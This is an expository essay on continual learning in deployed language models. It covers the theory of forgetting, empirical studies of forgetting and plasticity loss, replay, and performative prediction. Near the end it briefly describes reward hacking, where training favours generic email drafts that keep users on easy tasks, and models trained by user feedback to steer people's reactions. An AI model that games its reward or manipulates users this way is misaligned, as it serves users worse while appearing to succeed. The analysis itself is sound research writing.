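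The gradient of the squared error (halved, for convenience) is Xₘᵀ(Xₘw − yₘ), which is a combination of the task's input vectors. Training can therefore move the weights only in the directions of those inputs, and all of these directions are perpendicular to the solution set. If the weights travel perpendicular to a flat set until they reach it, they arrive at its nearest point. In other words, fitting the task projects the weights onto its solution set. Write Πₘ(w) for that nearest point, and let the modified objective be half the squared distance to it:

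fₘ(w) = ½‖w − Πₘ(w)‖²

The gradient of fₘ is w − Πₘ(w). One step of size 1 subtracts this from w, which gives Πₘ(w), the same point that ordinary training reaches after perhaps thousands of small steps. Unlike the original loss, which measures how wrong the answers are, fₘ measures how far the weights must move to correct them.

So each fine-tuning stage on a linear model is one step of stochastic gradient descent. The textbook result in the first section needed the step size to shrink because batches pull the weights in different directions even at the best point. But if one setting of the weights solves every task, the step size can stay fixed, because all the gradients are zero at that setting and the updates get smaller as the weights approach it.

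### Two tasks in two dimensions

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate this. The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks. Task A fixes the first coordinate, so any weights with w₁ = 1 solve it. Task B fixes the component at 45 degrees to the first axis, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 solve it. Training starts at (0, 0) and alternates between the tasks.

| After training on | Weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
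|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| A again | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 |
| B again | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.0625 | 0 |

Learning B undoes part of what was learned on A. This is forgetting, a loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. After the first round, the squared error on A is 0.25, and each further round divides it by four. After ten rounds it is below one millionth.

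If B's direction lies at an angle φ to A's, the squared error on A after the first round is sin²φ cos²φ, which is largest at 45 degrees. At 90 degrees the tasks don't interfere. At 10 degrees the error is only about 0.03, but each later round closes 3% of the remaining distance to (1, 1).

Whether Baseten's claim holds in this example depends on what each batch contains. One run on A and B together reaches (1, 1), while a run on A followed by a run on B ends at (1.5, 0.5), so splitting the training changes the result. If both batches had contained examples of A and B, the first run would have reached (1, 1) and the second would have changed nothing. The effect of the split also shrinks over time if the tasks keep recurring.

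### How fast forgetting falls

Evron and colleagues define forgetting after k tasks as the average loss of the current weights on all the tasks so far. Each of those losses was zero immediately after training on its task. Some task orders can keep this average above zero however long training continues. They proved that in a random order the average falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4), regardless of the number of weights or tasks. They proved the same rate for a long run that visits each task only once, in random order.

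No bound can fall faster than 1/k in the worst case, and earlier proven bounds fell much more slowly. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong proved a rate of 1/k^(3/4) for a closely related problem, the convergence of a 1937 method for solving linear equations one at a time, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how they reached 1/k in June with a proof that came from AI models. Gemini Deep Think connected the problem to a distant branch of mathematics, though it also cited a theorem that does not exist. ChatGPT Pro then turned the idea into a complete and fairly elementary proof.

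In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof and applied it directly to forgetting. For tasks drawn independently at random,

expected forgetting after k tasks ≤ 10R²‖w*‖²/k

where R is the largest norm of any task's input table and ‖w*‖ is the distance from the starting weights, at zero, to a common solution. If R²‖w*‖² = 1, this guarantees forgetting below 0.01 after 1,000 tasks. The 2025 bound that holds for models of any size needed about 60 billion. (A second 2025 bound falls as 1/k, but it grows with the size of the model or the number of tasks.)

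Part of the reason is geometric. Each fit moves the weights perpendicular to a set that contains w*, so by Pythagoras the squared distance to w* falls by the squared length of the move. The squared distance starts at ‖w*‖² and can't go below zero, so the squared lengths of all the moves add up to at most ‖w*‖². The corrections must therefore get smaller on average as tasks are added.

It is harder to show that the latest weights do well than to show that the average version does. Schliserman and Koren compare the run with copies that each skip one update. Because the tasks are random and independent, a copy that skips one of k + 1 updates behaves, on average, like a run of k updates. They show that the combined effect of skipping updates in this way stays bounded however long the run is, so a typical update can reduce the expected squared distance by only a constant divided by k. That reduction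 is the squared correction that the next task requires, so the expected error on a new task is equally small. Old tasks resemble new ones when the order is random, so this also bounds forgetting.

### Two users who disagree

Suppose two users send the same input, but one wants the answer 1 and the other wants 0. Let a single weight w be the model's answer. Fitting the first user sets w to 1 and fitting the second sets it to 0, so w keeps switching as training alternates between them. After each update, the squared error for the other user is 1.

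Each of these fits is still a projection and a single gradient step of size 1, so the continuity view is still right about the process. But the bound on forgetting no longer applies, because no setting of w satisfies both users.

Smaller steps narrow the swing. If each update moves w a tenth of the way to the requested answer, w ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47, and neither user gets what they asked for. Schliserman and Koren's general bound also covers conflicts like this when users arrive at random. For a fixed step size η, their bound on the excess error over the best compromise includes a term proportional to ησ², where σ² measures how strongly the individual tasks still pull w away from that compromise. More training does not remove this term. A smaller η shrinks it but also slows learning. A developer who plans T updates can choose η to balance the two, and the excess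 error then falls roughly as 1/√T. If nobody has planned a last update, there is no T to base η on, so the step size would have to keep shrinking as training goes on.

Telling the users apart removes the conflict. If the first user's input is (1, 1, 0) and the second's is (1, 0, 1), where the last two numbers identify the user, the weights (0, 1, 0) give each user the answer they want. Large models have plenty of spare weights for this, which is one reason Evron and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a common solution exists. The assumption is less reasonable when the right answer changes over time. Baseten gives the example of who is president of the United States, where the model should lose its old answer. Evron and colleagues' assumption excludes such cases, in which forgetting is beneficial.

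### Which premises hold after deployment

The equivalence holds only if the model is linear, each task has a solution, and training continues until the error is zero. The rates also require that one solution fits all the tasks and that the tasks come in a random order that doesn't depend on the model.

No language model is linear, before or after release. But very large networks behave almost linearly during training as long as their weights stay close to where they started, so the theorem may describe a short series of small updates quite well. Learning with no bound on how far the weights move eventually leaves that region, though a single fine-tuning stage with large steps can leave it too. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a class of deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a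 factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor.

User-driven data can break the premise of a common solution, as it did with the two users, and it can break the premise about order even when a common solution exists. Evron and colleagues point out that real tasks often change gradually instead of arriving at random. In the two-weight model, suppose that after A the tasks turn one degree at a time until they reach 90 degrees, and that (1, 1) solves every one of them. Each update moves the weights by less than 0.02, but the updates add up. After 90 of them, the weights are about (1.99, 1), and the squared error on A is 0.97, almost what it was before any training. A programmer whose projects change gradually over a year could supply similar data.

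The order may also depend on the model, for instance because users correct it wherever it does worst. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar rule that always picks the remaining task with the largest current error. This rule learned faster than a random order on random data and on sets of labelled photographs. But the paper also constructs collections of tasks, all with a common solution, on which one pass in this order leaves an average loss of about 1/8 of the maximum, however many tasks there are. Under a closely related rule, which picks the task that requires the largest move and may pick it again, the loss falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3). A model-dependent order is therefore not always harmful, but the random-order guarantee doesn't cover it. Schliserman and Koren's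 proof doesn't carry over, because skipping an update would also change which tasks came later. Even the results for model-dependent orders assume fixed tasks, so they may not apply when the model also influences the tasks' content.

Interleaving use with training doesn't violate any of the premises, since the weights take the same path whether or not anyone uses them along the way. But anyone who asked about A after the first round would have got 1.5 instead of 1, and the 10/k bound is uninformative that early. When R²‖w*‖² = 1, no task's loss can exceed 0.5 anyway, and 10/k only falls below 0.5 once k is above 20.

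The bound also applies only to average loss. For any k, it limits the expected total loss over all k tasks to 10, so 20 tasks could each have the maximum loss of 0.5. In a run of thousands of updates, safety training could be one of those 20 tasks.

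## How much is lost over a long run of updates?

The guarantees for linear models do not extend to a language model that has been updated a thousand times, so researchers have to measure what such a model loses. It can forget what it knew, and it can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things after much training. These losses can occur separately, since a network that has stopped learning may retain all its old answers.

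Early results on forgetting were encouraging. In 2022, Thomas Scialom, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Smaranda Muresan taught the language model T0 eight new tasks in a row and called the resulting model Continual-T0. Mixing in 1% of the data from earlier tasks was enough to largely preserve its old skills. But T0 predates today's chatbots and their reinforcement learning stages, and eight tasks is a short run.

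### What a single stage erases

The largest recent study, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026), covers single stages of further training. It tested nearly 30 before-and-after pairs of models on close to 100 sets of questions, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. An average score hides such losses, because a model that forgets ten US presidents and learns ten others scores the same as before.

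Lucky guesses can also look like forgetting. If each question has k options and accuracy goes from a to b, guessing alone should change about (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b) of the answers from right to wrong. With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, that is 2% of all questions. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this estimate from their counts.

A loss below 10% of questions counts as low here, and one between 10% and 20% as moderate. Teaching a model to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training a base model to reason had similar effects, and larger models generally forgot less. Forgetting was consistently high in OpenCodeReasoner, a family of models trained narrowly on code. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, since these models would give a number when the question asked for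 a letter.

Harmon and colleagues point out that this is far less forgetting than most earlier experiments on continual learning found. This gives the continuity view some support, at least for stages like these. But developers designed these stages, usually with a broad mix of data, and released the models that turned out well. Also, a 10% loss that is tolerable once would not be tolerable every week.

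### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, one after another. In one version, the model trained on a single sentence per fact, repeated in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth write, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when trained on repeated sentences and 46% when trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

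Accuracy on an earlier fact depended most on how the model learned the later ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later ten as repeated sentences, accuracy on the first fact fell to 8–9%, however carefully they had taught it. When they used varied examples, accuracy was 44–48%. Teaching a model a fact well therefore doesn't protect it if another user later trains the model on repeated sentences. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from the size of the updates, which the researchers did not control. Repeating one sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples.

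They also put each fact in the original model's prompt, and the model then answered 91% of questions correctly. This figure comes from lenient marking, which accepts an answer that states the fact without answering the question, so it is not directly comparable with 46%. A fairer comparison uses strict marking and only the questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. After twenty varied writes, the model answered about 46% of these correctly from its weights and 77% with the fact back in its prompt.

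The twenty writes also damaged skills unrelated to the facts. Even with varied examples, the average score on 100 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is a large loss for so little new knowledge, but ordinary updates may do less harm, because these facts were deliberately strange and most of them contradicted what the model had already learned.

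### Lost or out of reach?

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they knew exactly what their model had seen. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

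Facts about 100,000 people are unlikely to vanish in 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered facts not included in the retraining. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from the 150-step point, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the second task. The model still had most of the facts but no longer used them in the way the old questions required, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. Freezing the lower layers, where they traced much of the problem, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

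O'Neill and colleagues found similar traces. When their model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated sentences, the sentence stating that fact typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained in the original training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. But they did not show that anyone could recover the old answers.

If a frozen model still contains the knowledge but can't access it, the developer can restore access before release. With interleaved updates, people use the model while the knowledge is inaccessible, and someone has to notice the problem and still have suitable examples for retraining.

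### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

How much a model loses also depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings for each. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

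To see why, suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 50% of the time and in wording B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so it can remove the wrong answers and keep A and B in proportion, ending with A at 83% and B at 17%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use wording B pushes B towards 100%. Both methods make the model always right, but supervised fine-tuning changes it much more.

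The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. With p as the new model and q as the old one, the divergence is 2.30 for fine-tuning on B and 0.51 for reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers converges to whichever always-correct model has the smallest divergence of this kind from the old model.

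They then tested how well divergence predicts forgetting, using the other direction, KL(old ‖ new), measured on prompts from the new task. To run many complete experiments, they used a small network that had learned to recognize clothes and to sort digits into odd and even. Further training on the digits made it forget the clothes. A single curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The size of the weight change explained only 34–58%, depending on how they measured it. In language models, the curve explained 71%.

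Supervised fine-tuning can also keep the divergence small. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from training on answers close to what the model would already give, and on-policy data supplies them automatically.

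*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for moving away from the old model, but removing it made little difference in most of the paper's tests, and fresh data mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning still caused heavy forgetting when it used correct answers that the model had written before training began, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. Cursor's practice of gathering new data after each update may therefore help Tab and Composer keep old skills, although Cursor adopted it for other reasons.

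On-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, does not always give the best results. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, training a model to match the word probabilities of a teacher, which here was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt. Training on the teacher's answers left 13% accuracy on earlier facts, and training on the model's own answers left 27–31%. Both were worse than the 46% from plain supervised fine-tuning on varied examples.

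### Later tests of the KL relation

Later work casts doubt on the relation between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it while teaching new knowledge to a Qwen model and a Llama model. Greater divergence correlated moderately with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on a dataset of biomedical questions. Each correlation rested on only six results, so these findings don't refute the relation.

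Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason why it might fail. Forgetting happens on old tasks, so the change in behaviour that matters is the change on old prompts. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. They prove that

change in old-task score ≤ B√(HK/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 100 and K = 0.001, the score can change by at most 0.22. That is a loose limit for such a small divergence, but it doesn't depend on how the model was updated.

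They also tested reinforcement learning on a harder sequence of tasks, in which a Qwen model that handles images and text learned medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have learned older ones in pretraining, which would make forgetting look milder than it is.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
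|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points over five tasks, which is about half as much as supervised fine-tuning lost but still serious. Adding a penalty for divergence on the current task reduced the loss to 6.5 points but made the model slightly worse at learning. Luo and colleagues' method finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and limits further changes to them. It needs no old data, which is useful if users' conversations cannot be stored for long.

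Reinforcement learning also limited forgetting in other short sequences of tasks. In *TSRL* (2026), agents learned household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments in turn, and plain reinforcement learning preserved the earlier skills best. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when models that control robots learned a series of tasks using a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters together. Removing any one of the three made the old skills less stable. The findings about reinforcement learning therefore apply better to deployed systems that share these conditions, and a small model trained on old logs would share few of them.

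### Replay and mixed order

Replay, the simplest defence against forgetting, means keeping some earlier examples and mixing them into each new batch. Fully mixed order goes further by shuffling the data from all tasks together instead of presenting one task at a time.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect with a simplified model that divides its probability between an old behaviour and a new one. If supervised fine-tuning uses only new examples, the best fit gives the old behaviour no probability. If a fraction λ of the examples are old ones, mixed in as replay, the best fit gives the old behaviour a probability of λ. A reinforcement learning objective that already favours keeping the old behaviour doesn't need replay to preserve it, though replay can still help when batches are small.

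In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, keeping 20% of the old data for replay raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 77%, while keeping 50% raised it only to 81%. Replay worked much better than freezing layers, and the model still learned almost all the new answers.

Order matters even within a single task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful answers that models wrote during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. They then trained fresh copies of the models on these answers, in their original order or shuffled. For each problem, they recorded the model's best success rate so far and how far its current rate had fallen below that.

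The original order led to more forgetting than shuffling in all six comparisons. A Llama model learning to code fell an average of 12.4 points from its best in the original order and 4.3 points after shuffling. But the original order also produced higher peaks in all six. Final accuracy was better after shuffling in four of the six.

A deployed system can't fully shuffle its data, because future examples don't exist yet, but it can replay past ones. Shen and colleagues tested this by adding past successes to ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, replay reduced the average drop from the model's best performance from 17.5 points to 4.5, and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. On puzzles where letters stand for digits, final accuracy rose from 31.8% to 58.6%. Without replay, the model forgot how to solve some puzzles, so it never again produced a correct answer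 to learn from.

These runs drew problems at random from a fixed set, with automatic grading and no users. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause forgetting even when the tasks don't change, which counts against the idea that the risk of long training comes from deployment. It also means that on-policy data does not fully prevent forgetting, even in a laboratory.

### Losing the ability to learn

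Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied the other kind of loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn new tasks. They trained networks on long series of small tasks, such as telling apart two kinds of photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a new pair for each task. The networks gradually became worse at learning new pairs, until deep networks learned no better than shallow ones. In a 2023 version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Accuracy was measured on the task the network had just practised, so forgetting cannot explain the fall. They found the same problem in reinforcement learning, and across many variations in the network and training method.

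Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Weights often grow during long training, and in networks that rescale their internal signals, larger weights can make each step less effective. Some units become dormant, staying almost inactive whatever the input. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small share of the least-used units to random values. Other methods shrink all the weights a little and add noise, or penalize large weights more heavily.

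Those networks were small and most had no pretraining, so it was unclear whether language models have the same problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents words. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens in each block, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned.

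At first, practice with other languages helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower at it. The decline began after the first round in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small, and it was often hard to separate from differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese. They fitted the start of the decline with

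T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of language blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues. In that study, models with 1 billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than about 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent decline at that point. The agreement is encouraging, but the larger models are 22 times the size of the largest model used for the formula, and two of the eight models lie noticeably off the line.

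The researchers also trained their three smallest models on a shuffled mixture of the eight languages, and these models lost plasticity too. After 475 billion tokens of mixed training, the model with 27 million weights became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at its first test. When the languages came in blocks, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The result supports the continuity view, because it shows that ordinary pretraining can also cause the loss. None of the proposed mechanisms explained all the results. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the model with 12 million weights kept getting worse without any further rise in dormant units.

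It isn't known whether fine-tuning a large model causes the same decline. The language experiment used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.003, while Shen and colleagues tried rates from 0.0000006 to 0.000006 for reinforcement learning. Rates as low as Shen's may delay the decline for a very long time. *Simple Recipe Works* found that its robot models remained good at learning new tasks, but its sequences were far too short to rule out a slow decline.

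### A year of updates

If Cursor's loops ran around the clock at the published speeds, Tab would receive about 4,400 to 5,800 updates a year and Composer about 1,750. The experiments with the largest models have the shortest sequences of updates.

| Experiment or product | Model | Length of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Released models before and after training | Up to 32 billion weights | One stage per comparison |
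| Image-and-text tasks | 2 to 8 billion weights | 5 tasks |
| Invented facts | 4 billion weights | 20 writes |
| Languages in rotation | Up to 314 million weights | Up to 384 blocks |
| Pairs of photographs | Small image networks | At least 2,000 tasks |
| Composer, one year | Not published | About 1,750 updates |
| Tab, one year | Not published | About 4,400 to 5,800 updates |

These counts don't all use the same unit. One language block contains 9,537 gradient steps, so 384 blocks make about 3.7 million. One update to Tab may be a single step on a very large batch. Counted in steps, a year of Tab is not extraordinary, since one of Shen and colleagues' runs on logic puzzles lasted more than 5,500 steps. This gives the continuity view some support. But that run used the same fixed set of problems throughout, while programmers change their projects, languages and tools over a year. No experiment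 here combines a model with billions of weights, thousands of updates and data that keep changing.

We can't fill this gap by extending the existing curves. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the general score fell by about 0.9 points per write. That decline could level off or suddenly get worse, so a straight line, which would reach zero around the 87th write, isn't a reliable forecast. Even the direction of the change in score is uncertain over long runs. In the linear theory, average forgetting falls as random tasks accumulate, provided one setting of the weights solves them all.

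Very small losses also become important when there is no last update. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a bound that limits the forgetting from one update to a constant times the divergence between consecutive versions on old prompts, plus a small remainder. The bounds for separate updates add up. If each update changed an old skill by 0.01 percentage points, an ordinary test would not detect the change, but 5,000 updates would lower the skill by 50 percentage points if every change were a loss. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, the typical total change would be only about 0.7 points. Small losses can also add up during a finite training stage, but its developer can measure the total at the end. When updates continue indefinitely, someone has to choose when to measure and which earlier version to compare against.

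### Starting again from a clean checkpoint

A supporter of the continuity view can reply that the developer could keep the original tested checkpoint and a log of what the deployed model has learned from. Every month, say, the developer would retrain the original on the log, test the result and use it to replace the live model. This would turn an endless sequence of updates into a series of finite ones. Plasticity would return to its original level each time, and the developer could shuffle the month's data instead of training on it in the order it arrived.

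This differs from resetting the network to random weights, which also throws away its pretraining. *FIRE* (2026) tried such a reset on a GPT model with 0.1 billion weights, and the reset model did not outperform the one that had lost plasticity. *FIRE*'s partial reset, which changes the weights while trying to preserve what the model has learned, did better. Averaging the old and new weights is another compromise, but Harmon and colleagues found it did not reliably reduce forgetting. In two of their three cases, even a small share of the old weights made the model worse.

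Returning to a clean checkpoint has drawbacks. The log must contain everything worth keeping, and it gets longer each month unless the developer discards something. Users may also want their data deleted. The logged answers come from later versions of the model, so they are no longer on-policy for the original, and some of the protection against forgetting may disappear. But when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned an original model on answers from a version that had already been through reinforcement learning, the original learned as well and forgot as little as that version had. Training on the latest version's answers may also pass on its bad habits.

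At Tab's speed, a monthly reset still leaves 360 to 480 updates between clean checkpoints, at least 18 times as many as in the test with invented facts. Resetting more often costs more but leaves less time for losses to build up. A fixed interval also lets the developer test the full run of updates before release, by putting a model through 500 of them and measuring what it has lost, which would be impossible if the sequence had no end.

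## What changes when the model shapes its own training data?

When a model learns from its users, each version influences the data for the next update. It affects what people ask for as well as how they react, since people may bring harder tasks to a model that handles them well.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example of two models that write emails. Everyone starts with a routine request. People who get an unusable draft leave, people who get a usable but generic draft make another routine request, and people who get an excellent draft try something harder, such as an email raising a concern about their team's direction. Models A and B both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but 80% of B's drafts are excellent, compared with 10% of A's. On difficult requests, 70% of B's drafts are usable, compared with 30% of A's.

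If 100 people try each model, A's second round contains 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while B's contains 10 routine and 80 difficult. A succeeds on 83% of these and B on 72%. Averaged over both rounds, A scores 87% and B scores 81%, even though B is at least as good as A at both kinds of request. A training method that maximized this score could favour generic drafts because they keep people on easy tasks. Li points out that this is a form of reward hacking. Conversely, people who have learned that a model is bad at a task may stop asking for it, so nobody notices at first when a new version can do it.

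### Guarantees for fixed and changing data

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that a model's future data will come from the same source as its training data. A generalization bound, for example, limits the gap between a model's error on the examples used to choose it and its error on new ones. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 questions and picks the best. If the questions are independent samples from one source, there is at least a 95% chance that every model's measured error rate is within 2.3 percentage points of its expected error rate on new questions from that source. If releasing the chosen model changes what people ask, the bound no longer limits how often it will be wrong.

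Regret bounds don't need a fixed source. In each round t, the learner chooses weights θₜ, data arrive, and the learner incurs a loss ℓₜ(θₜ). After T rounds its regret is

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ ℓₜ(θ)

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Researchers call a method "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, even when an opponent sees the current weights θₜ before choosing the data. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). One standard bound on its regret after T rounds is 1.5GD√T, where G is the largest possible gradient size and D is the width of the allowed range of weights. If GD = 1, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.015.

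Regret bounds therefore still hold for user-driven data, but they guarantee less than they seem to, because the best model in hindsight is scored on data that people produced while using other models. Nobody knows what data people would have produced if they had used that model from the start.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data its predecessor produced:

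θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θₜ)

Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with longer predicted watch times more prominently. For one video, let the prediction be θ and the average watch time be 1 + eθ, where e measures how strongly the prediction affects watch time. The average is the best prediction under squared error, so retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = 1 + eθₜ.

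| Retraining rounds | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With e = 0.5, the prediction approaches 2, and each round halves the remaining distance. A model that predicts 2 is performatively stable, meaning it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. With e = 1.2, the equation also has a stable solution, at −5, but each round moves the prediction 20% further from it.

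Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It requires a limit on the map's sensitivity, ε: if the weights change by some distance, the data distribution may move by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the movement of the data by the average distance that examples would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.) The loss must also curve upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, and its gradient may change at most β times as fast as the weights or the data. If

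ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by εβ/γ or less. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. Without any one of these assumptions, retraining can fail to settle. A language model's loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to one.

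Smaller updates prevent overshooting but don't stop a prediction from reinforcing itself. If each update moves the prediction only a tenth of the way to the new average, then at e = 1.2 the distance from −5 still grows, by 2% per update instead of 20%. Smaller updates do help when a prediction pushes the outcome the other way, as when a traffic app reports a clear road and drivers then fill it. With e = −1.2, full retraining gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 and the swings keep growing, while updates a tenth of the size settle at about 0.45.

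People also remember earlier versions of the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, consider a case in which the new average is 1 + e × (the previous average) + eθ, where θ is the model's prediction. Retraining then converges only if e is below 0.5. At e = 0.6, it would settle at 2.5 if people responded only to the current model, but it diverges if their habits carry over. Short tests also understate the effect of changing the prediction. At e = 0.4, raising the prediction by 1 and keeping it there raises the average by 0.4 at first and by 0.67 eventually.

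### A stable model may not be the best one

In the video example with e = 0.5, the stable prediction also has the lowest possible error, but Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show that this isn't always so. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability q, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. If the model predicts 83% instead, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833. The prediction is further from the true probability, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

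Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, use the terms "learning" and "steering" for these two ways of reducing error. Learning fits the model better to the current data, while steering changes the data to make them easier to fit. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it.

Reinforcement learning from users can train a model to steer people, because the reward comes after a person has reacted to the answer. An answer that changes the person's reaction can get as much reward as one that serves the person better. Repeated retraining doesn't optimize for steering, since it fits data that people have already produced.

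### What if people respond strongly?

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires the model's influence to be weak. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes this requirement by analyzing the stability of a mixture that picks one of the model's past versions at random each time someone uses the system. For any no-regret method, this mixture is approximately stable no matter how people respond to each version. This is because the mixture's average loss on its own data equals the learner's average loss during training, and the same data determine how well any fixed alternative would have scored. The alternative's advantage is therefore at most the average regret, which tends to zero.

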